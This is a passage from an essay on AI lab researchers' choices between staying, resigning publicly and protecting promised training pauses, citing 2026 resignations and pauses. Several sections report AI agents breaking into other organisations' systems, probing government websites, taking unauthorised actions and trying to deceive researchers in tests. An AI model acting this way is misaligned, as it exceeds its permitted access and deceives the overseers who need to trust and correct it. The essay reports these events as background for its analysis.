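A start-up can speed up AI development more than either existing company could alone. Suppose the 30% of researchers who resign found a third company and raise enough money to buy as many chips as each of the other two has. If computing power has a weight of 0.6, as in the earlier formula, the start-up advances at 62% of an established company's normal speed. The three companies' combined speed is then 24% higher than the original two's. Even with 8% as many chips as each rival, the start-up would offset the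 slowdown at the company its founders left.

Adding companies' speeds together overstates the effect, because they repeat much of one another's work. The start-up may also buy chips that a rival would otherwise have used. Still, anyone who wants to slow AI has reason to be wary of investors offering to fund a safer competitor. A start-up that only does safety research and never trains a frontier model avoids most of this problem but may struggle to attract the same investors.

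### "Someone worse will replace me"

Benton described safety researchers who feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to take over if they stop, and they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. But a company that loses a careful researcher hires whoever was next on its list, who economists would call the marginal replacement, and not the most reckless person in the industry. The researchers' worry is easy to believe because everyone can think of someone worse.

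A resigning researcher's replacement may come from another AI company, which then has its own vacancy to fill. If three in five hires come from other AI companies and the rest from outside the field, one resignation leads to an average of 2.5 hires before someone from outside fills the last vacancy. That outsider may be a new graduate with no influence at a different company, while the resigner's own job has gone to an experienced researcher who may be just as worried about AI.

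When a researcher who is worried about safety resigns, the chance that the replacement is also worried depends on how the employer hires. If a fifth of qualified applicants are worried and the company ignores this when choosing among them, the chance is one in five. Zarkesh believed that Anthropic selects for altruistic people, which would make the chance higher there. At a company that prefers recruits who don't complain, it could be close to zero.

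Whether a replacement worries about safety matters most in jobs that leave a lot to personal judgement, and less for an engineer who only makes training runs faster. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, in late 2025 to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Two equally clever people could do that job very differently, and millions of users might notice.

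Researchers sometimes say both that resigning would achieve nothing because they are easy to replace, and that they know so much that joining a rival would be dangerous. Either reason for staying may be sound, but few people can honestly give both. Someone whose employer can replace them within weeks probably wouldn't help a rival much more than the replacement would, and the rival could have hired that person instead. Someone with rare knowledge could help a rival a great deal, but their employer would have no ready replacement, so leaving the industry would slow the work down.

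Company leaders make the same argument on a larger scale. Amodei warned that declining to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. That may be true if every American company stopped. But if Anthropic alone stopped, most of its customers and many of its staff would go to OpenAI and Google, so other American companies would replace it, at least at first. Anyone who defends Anthropic on these grounds has to show that its American rivals are much more dangerous. Comparing it with the Chinese government makes the case look stronger than it is.

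Even if the replacement argument is right, people who stay still have to decide what to do in the job. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you could do it more safely than others. But he was confident that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the situation that seems to require it. By that standard, an engineer who stays at Anthropic because someone less careful might take their place should at least sign conditional pledges, press for outside inspectors and object when managers weaken a promise.

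Staff who are thinking of resigning can often find out more about their likely replacement than they realise. Anyone who has interviewed candidates for their own team knows roughly who came second last time and whether that person asked about safety. If the runner-up seemed as worried about safety as they are, fear of a less careful replacement is no reason to stay.

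## Resigning in public to warn others

Someone who resigns and publicly explains why can influence politicians and other researchers even if the employer changes nothing. Unlike a joint threat, a public resignation doesn't need hundreds of signers or a deadline, but it works only if people outside the company listen and believe the warning.

### Why giving something up makes a warning credible

Staff risk little by signing an open letter that their managers support, as managers at OpenAI and Anthropic supported "Pacing the Frontier". Researchers are more convincing when they give up pay or shares to warn the public, or leave the industry instead of joining a rival, because the sacrifice is evidence that they believe the warning.

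Such a sacrifice is good evidence that the person is sincere, but people also give up fortunes for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Outsiders need to know what the person could have seen, and whether anyone else who saw it agrees.

In a large company, somebody may well resign in protest even if the company is careful. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning in protest in any year if the company is careful and a 1 in 500 chance if it is careless. On average, one researcher a year would resign in protest if the company were careful and four if it were careless, but the number would vary from year to year.

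| Protest resignations in a year | Chance if the company is careful | Chance if it is careless |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63% | 98% |
| At least four | 2% | 57% |

An outsider who thinks there is a 20% chance that the company is careless should raise that to only 28% on hearing that somebody has resigned in protest, but to 88% on hearing that at least four people have. This assumes that they decided independently. If three of them left because they had read the first one's post, their resignations add less evidence.

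What people say and do after leaving can also weaken the evidence. When John Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo counted him among the safety researchers who were giving up on the company. But Schulman had said publicly that a lack of support for alignment was not his reason for leaving. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that he went to Anthropic and then, six months later, to Thinking Machines. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, also went to Thinking Machines. Both may have been worried about safety, but outsiders can't tell that from their move to a well-funded start-up.

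### Leike and Kokotajlo

On 17 May 2024, Jan Leike gave his reasons for leaving OpenAI. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike had led that team, so he could report this from experience. OpenAI could have disproved a false claim by publishing figures.

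Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Later that month the company set up a safety and security committee that included Altman. OpenAI also broke up Leike's team, so his resignation led to promises about safety but did not save the group whose work he was defending.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month before Leike. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that only about 16 were left by August. Kokotajlo said those who left had not coordinated and were "just people sort of individually giving up". His estimate gave outsiders some idea of how many people had left, mostly quietly. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

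Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, also wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of the most powerful models. They argued that OpenAI's objections to the bill did not seem to be in good faith. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

### Agreements not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused, as Kokotajlo did, could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed.

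The news site Vox published the terms on the day Leike posted his criticism. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, but Vox then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares. Within a week OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Of the changes OpenAI made in 2024, this is the easiest to credit to someone who resigned. Kokotajlo's refusal drew attention to one specific practice, which reporters could verify by checking the contracts and OpenAI could easily end. A company would find it much harder to satisfy critics who say it puts products before safety.

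Non-disparagement agreements like OpenAI's make it hard to interpret silence. If 20 people leave and none complains, they may all have been happy with the company or bound not to criticize it. People who speak anyway are more believable because of what they risk, but there are far fewer of them. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

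Google DeepMind's lifelong ban, which the company began to reconsider after Sofia Liguori resigned, came to light in 2026. British law voids such a ban where it would prevent legally protected whistleblowing. But the law mostly protects reports of specific wrongdoing or danger, so a general warning that the industry is moving too fast may not qualify.

A company that sued a former researcher for warning of a catastrophe would probably spread the warning further, so its threat to enforce the agreement may be a bluff. But a researcher with a mortgage and most of their savings in company shares might not want to risk a lawsuit.

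### Sharma and Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and at the company. But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that he did not specify why he was leaving. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for expressing deep concern about "something".

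Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay. She objected to the company's advertising plans and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. Readers could judge the advertising plans, and OpenAI could reverse them. Sharma's letter gave Anthropic nothing definite to answer, although he had led a safety team there and probably knew of particular decisions that troubled him. He may have felt unable to describe them without revealing confidential information.

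Fortune put Sharma's audience at roughly 1 million views in the first 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gave more than 7 million, though they may have counted at different times. The higher figure is close to the 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024, and neither resignation drew anything like the reaction Jacob Coxon got that September.

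### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon posted his resignation on the evening of 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of training a model. Axios reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his first shares there would have vested. He still held OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if investors took his criticism of that company seriously.

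Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His resignation was therefore evidence of what people at the companies believed and feared, not of misconduct.

Critics soon questioned Coxon's motives. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall that the story had become a lot more complicated. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) noted that The Wall Street Journal had published an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy had shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently planned the publicity, as anyone who wants to be heard might, but that doesn't affect whether he was right.

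Coxon's short time at Anthropic was less of a problem because colleagues there backed him. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find a way to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Five days after the post, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, according to paddo.

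Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton had left Anthropic about two weeks before publishing an essay on 11 September, though some reports presented the comment as support from a current employee. Coxon's resignation did not cause Benton to leave, but Benton said it was the reason for writing about the decision sooner than planned.

According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which people admit to a view they had kept private once they see others doing so. Kuran's theory of revolutions describes the same process. The idea fits only partly, because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said years earlier that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nolan also cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad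 at 5%. A careful reader could already have known most of what Coxon's colleagues said, but many people were hearing it for the first time, and from staff who were still at the company.

### Why so many people noticed

Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's.

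Coxon and Leike gave much the same warning, so the message alone can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg (2026) argued in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the public had become more willing to hear it. Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March, around the time Sharma resigned. In a recent poll, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that electricity bills and fears about jobs had made AI a central issue in the November elections. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also broken out of their test environments that summer, so the danger no longer sounded hypothetical.

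Lichtenberg also suggested a less flattering explanation, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true, so 169 million views don't make Coxon's warning better supported than Sharma's. Luck can also affect a cascade. If a few popular accounts had ignored the first post, Hubinger might have had nothing to reply to.

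The polls help explain why Coxon found an audience, but they can't show whether he changed anyone's mind, because they were about data centres, not extinction. To measure his effect on public opinion, pollsters would need to have asked similar people the same question about AI risk just before and just after 8 September.

### What Coxon changed

Members of Congress responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had fought to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. In Britain, a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development.

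But the Republican leaders of the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the election. A senior Democrat told Solender that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. That could become a bigger problem for Coxon if 2030 arrives without a disaster, because he had written that AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People may then take the next warning less seriously, even though he was describing a risk and not a certainty.

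The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited him with bringing Cruz together with senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block models that posed catastrophic risks. But other factors also contributed in the same weeks.

| What followed | Link to Coxon | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and Marks spoke out | They were replying to his posts | Both already held these views |
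| Amodei published a plan to slow the frontier | It appeared four days later | Amodei said he had become convinced over several months |
| Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI | He did so within days | He was already drafting it, according to paddo |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune backed a testing bill | The News International credits his resignation | The summer's security breaches, and four days is very little time to write a bill |
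| AI company leaders signed a voluntary safety pledge with President Trump | It followed three weeks of public debate | The breaches and the coming election |

Coxon clearly prompted his colleagues to speak, and he probably affected when Amodei published. The evidence that he influenced the bills and the pledge is weaker, because the breaches gave politicians and executives a reason to act anyway. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Trump was still dismissing the warnings as fearmongering in mid-September. The document he and the company leaders signed at the end of the month was not binding and looked hastily written, according to *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026).

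There is less sign that Coxon changed what the companies trained. Because of the breaches, both had already taken steps to pause training before he resigned. On the day of his post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Coxon suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". An employer can respond to a public resignation by agreeing about the danger and rejecting the remedy, which is a much smaller concession than giving in to a joint threat to quit.

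### Robinson and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he knew much more than most employees about how the company decided a model was ready.

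Robinson wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". The company releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models get more capable. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) also reported that he complained about the company's pace. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one mistake could not cause a disaster.

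OpenAI answered that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. That may be true, but Robinson was objecting to a method of making improvements after things go wrong. OpenAI could have given a better answer by naming a launch it had delayed because of one of his reports. Robinson's case would also have been stronger if he had identified a launch that went ahead despite one of his reports.

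Robinson's resignation became public shortly after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that the news site TechCrunch's report on the resignation did not mention any connection between the two events. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may discourage other safety staff from sharing concerns outside the company.

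### Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He urged anyone at a frontier company who truly puts safety first to leave (Bengio, 2026).

Bengio drew partly on his own experience. He had played down the dangers for years because he loved his work, and he suspected others were doing the same. He thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with their employers' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that a company must win the race to keep worse rivals from winning, because he believed no company or country was ready to build such AI safely. He did not expect governments to regulate in time.

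People who left could go to his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to design AI that will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This makes his advice more practical, but he also stands to gain if people follow it, because he needs staff.

Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Demis Hassabis has made the strongest case for staying inside. After failing to win DeepMind a more independent legal structure within Google, he concluded that earning trust from the inside was better. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that people with a seat at the table can help decide safety questions when they come up. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, replied that Hassabis had such a seat when Google signed and that the contract still contained no binding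 limits.

Joe Carlsmith made a different case when he joined Anthropic in 2025. He thought the company might play a part in human extinction and that no private company should be allowed to impose such a risk, but he believed he could do some good by working on Claude's character. He was defending his decision to work there, not the company's existence, so Bengio's doubts about the race don't fully address his argument.

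Hassabis and Carlsmith spoke before Bengio's appeal, but the reaction to Coxon is another argument for staying. Hubinger's agreement mattered because he still ran alignment science at Anthropic. If he and Marks had left a year earlier, Coxon would have been a recent recruit whom nobody inside was willing to support. Resigning in public may therefore work best when some people stay to confirm the warnings of those who left.

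Staff who stay can also report problems to the authorities. Since January 2026, California has barred frontier developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the state about a serious danger. The law gives less protection to people in other roles, including pretraining researchers like Coxon, and it helps the public only if someone reports a danger.

Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic for METR, which published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August. METR's staff can learn things that most outsiders can't and can criticise a company without working for it, though they depend on companies for access. Benton wants companies to reveal more about how fast their models are improving, report near misses and submit to independent checks. Benton also warned that companies which agreed to slow down together could currently face antitrust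 lawsuits, and resignations would not solve that problem.

The case for staying is weakest for people who neither influence decisions nor speak up. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were trying to do their own work as safely as they could. Someone in that position helps the company but achieves little for the public by staying.

That can be hard to notice. Kokotajlo thinks he probably did some good at OpenAI, but he had been considering leaving even before the November 2023 crisis and wishes he had left then. Researchers who decide to stay could write down now which decisions would make them resign, and give the list to a friend outside the company who will ask about it.

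## Protecting a pause that a company has already promised

If a company has already promised to stop under stated conditions, its researchers have less to write when they set out which decisions would make them resign. Breaking the promise would also damage the reputations of the company's leaders, because recruits, customers and regulators would have less reason to believe their next one.

Protecting a pause can also take less effort than forcing one. To halt a training run, worried engineers have to interrupt colleagues who want to finish it. If the run has already stopped, the worried engineers can decline to restart it, and managers have to find someone else who knows how.

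Fear of losing staff will make managers keep a promise to pause only if they think breaking it is likely enough to cause a walkout. A walkout requires that staff learn the run has restarted, that enough of them agree this breaks the promise, and that those who agree then leave. Suppose a walkout would cost the company four times what it would gain by restarting early. Managers should then keep the run paused if they think the chance of a walkout is above one in four. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last column is the product of the other three.

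| Promise | Staff find out | Enough agree it is a breach | They leave | Chance of a walkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named run stays off until 15 January | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |
| The run stays off until safeguards are good enough | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| A named run stays off until 15 January, but few staff can see whether it is on | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |

Staff are equally willing to leave in every row, but only the first promise would hold. For the second to hold, the company would have to lose more than 11 times as much from a walkout as it gained by restarting.

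### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2023 safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time.

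On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this requirement. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

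Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it chose to publish goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave TIME a blunter reason, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic could only have discovered that the thresholds were ambiguous by trying to apply them. But it already had competitors in 2023, and it could have made the original promise conditional on what they did. METR, the evaluation organisation, had suggested wording for such an escape clause.

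Some staff had described the promise as much firmer than it proved to be. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and defended the change, thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

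No group of Anthropic employees is known to have threatened to resign over the change. Mrinank Sharma had left two weeks earlier, but his letter gave no specific reason. Jacob Coxon joined the company a few months after it dropped the promise, because he still thought it was more cautious than OpenAI.

Many staff may have agreed that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. They also had little to organise around, because Anthropic changed the rule before it had required a pause for any model, so nobody could point to a training run that broke the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. That is right, but a company can avoid ever breaking its promises by rewriting them early enough.

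Staff who want to protect a promise need to treat any change to its wording as a possible breach. They could ask the company to give three months' notice of changes, or to have an outside body approve them. Without such a rule, it is hard even to keep track of the wording. Anthropic, for example, reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

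According to TIME, version 3.0 did include a promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Staff could hardly enforce that promise, because both conditions depend on what the leaders believe.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company stopped some work immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended. It also had evidence that a coming model,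 Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself.

Ten days later OpenAI started the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were already in place. That may have been a good reason to restart, but OpenAI had not published a restart date or a test that the run had to pass. An engineer who thought ten days was too short therefore could not have shown colleagues that the company had broken its promise.

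OpenAI has set one rule that staff could enforce. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Dozens of people might know if a manager overruled the pause, and they could agree beforehand to refuse to continue.

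Anthropic's pause was harder to follow from outside. On 14 August the company said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Depending on what "several weeks" means, the pause may already have begun when Anthropic said it would not need one. Because people outside the company didn't know about the pause, they could not have checked whether Anthropic kept to it.

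Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of "Pacing the Frontier", the staff letter of 28 July. The letter can't have caused OpenAI's first stoppage, which began before the letter came out. It may have encouraged both companies to do more afterwards, but they also had strong reasons to do so because their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

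Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and three others who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. If Freedman is right, managers were responding to the risk that staff would leave, without anyone having to organise a threat. But he was judging from outside the company, and OpenAI's own account doesn't mention staff leaving.

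On 25 September, four weeks after restarting the large run, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. Its agents had done things on US government websites that nobody had asked them to do. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also expected to have to pause again as AI developed. Its promise about resuming is the second kind in the table, because OpenAI's managers decide when they are confident.

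The clearest sign of staff influence came three days later, when OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that in tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Beaumont described the release as delayed, but *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (AFP, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

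No report mentions a threat to resign. The researchers tested the model and told managers what they had found, which supports Schoppa's point that voice can work by giving leaders information. But OpenAI gave up only one release, a few weeks after launching the previous Astra model, which is a much smaller concession than a long halt to training.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next main training run gives staff something more definite to protect. Many engineers will know whether the run has started, and they would probably agree that starting it in December would break the promise. After six weeks, Anthropic can start the run without breaking the promise about timing. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the delay is also meant to ensure the model meets safety standards. Staff would have to argue about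 whether the model met them.

### Researchers who want to keep building

A company that pauses may lose researchers who joined to build more capable models. They could move to a rival that is still training models, and they might threaten to do so together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to join Microsoft in 2023. Managers who expect this have another reason not to pause.

Some indirect evidence supports the worry. People reportedly left DeepMind partly out of frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and a pause would take away some of the computing power that leading researchers care about. But when executives explain why they can't stop alone, they usually cite rivals, customers or China, and seldom their own staff.

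Freedman's comment and Anthropic's record both suggest the opposite. Freedman thought the pause had kept researchers at OpenAI. In SignalFire's figures, Anthropic kept more of its recent recruits than OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta did, and its promise to stop was mostly in force during the years covered. But this shows only that people will work for a company that says it might pause. The actual pauses in 2026 were partial and lasted weeks, while Anthropic's staff were waiting for its shares to start trading. Few people would have given up a fortune by quitting over a few weeks without a large training run. Keeping researchers through a year-long pause would be much harder.

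The size of the loss depends mostly on who leaves. At Anthropic's usual rate, a company would lose about 3% of its researchers during a three-month pause. If that tripled to about 9%, the earlier formula implies that the extra departures would slow the company by a little over 2% until it replaced them. That is about nine days a year, which is small next to the three months it gave up by pausing. But if the people who left were the 5% who did half of the useful work in the earlier example, the company would lose nearly three more months of progress in the first year after the pause.

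Such departures would also leave a more worried staff, because the least worried researchers would go first, unlike at Hirschman's school. Those who stayed would find it easier to protect the next pause, but the rival that hired those who left would become more eager to race.

### Keeping a team together

A pause that bound every company would remove most of this problem, because researchers could not escape it by changing jobs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the temporary pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would suspend AI development until the United States had a federal regulator, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The administration opposes stopping, and Axios reported that Treasury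 Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because he believed China wouldn't. Researchers could still move abroad under an American law, though few would find as many chips there.

Until governments act, a company can give idle teams other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers onto security starting in April. OpenAI's pause created a great deal of engineering work, because the company had to isolate its research computers from the internet and build monitors that use roughly 20% as much computing power as the work they watch. People who enjoy making large systems run well might like this work, but those who mainly want to see what a bigger model can do probably won't, and may leave if the pause goes on for long.

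Companies could also offer paid leave and let shares keep vesting during the pause. If 500 researchers earned $1 million a year each, three months' leave would cost $125 million in pay, a little over 1% of what Epoch AI estimated Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Rivals might use those three months to recruit the researchers, so the company might pay a bonus to those who stayed until the leave ended. But the bonus might also discourage worried researchers from leaving, which would weaken any threat to quit if managers restarted early. Staff could ask for a contract that pays the bonus immediately if the company breaks its promise.

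### Why rivals can't simply agree not to hire

It would probably be illegal in the United States for Anthropic and Google to promise not to hire from OpenAI while OpenAI is paused. Employers compete for workers much as they compete for customers, and the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain that competition.

In 2010, the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, alleging that pairs of them had agreed not to cold-call each other's employees. In 2007, for example, Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Google's Eric Schmidt about a recruiter who had approached an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a five-year ban on such agreements. About 64,000 workers then brought a class action against these companies and Lucasfilm. The seven companies paid $435 million in total,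 or roughly $6,800 per worker before legal fees.

Those agreements mostly stopped companies from approaching each other's employees, who could still apply for jobs themselves. A promise not to hire anyone from OpenAI would be more restrictive. The department treats such a promise as illegal in itself unless it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, so the companies couldn't defend it by showing that it did little harm. Since 2016 the department has warned that it may prosecute these agreements as crimes, although it has lost most of the cases it has brought.

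A good motive would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that blamed competition for unsafe models would be making much the same argument.

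A company may still decide by itself not to recruit from a paused rival, but if several did so after discussing it, a court could infer an agreement. Congress could also exempt such agreements from antitrust law. In 2004 it protected the system that matches new doctors to hospitals from antitrust lawsuits, after some doctors had sued over it. Lawmakers willing to do this for AI companies could probably order the pause itself, which would reduce the need for a ban on hiring.

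A ban, even if lawful, would stop keen builders from moving to a rival, but it would also take the best outside offers away from colleagues who might threaten to resign if managers restarted early. Those colleagues could still threaten to leave the industry, but far fewer would be prepared to do it.
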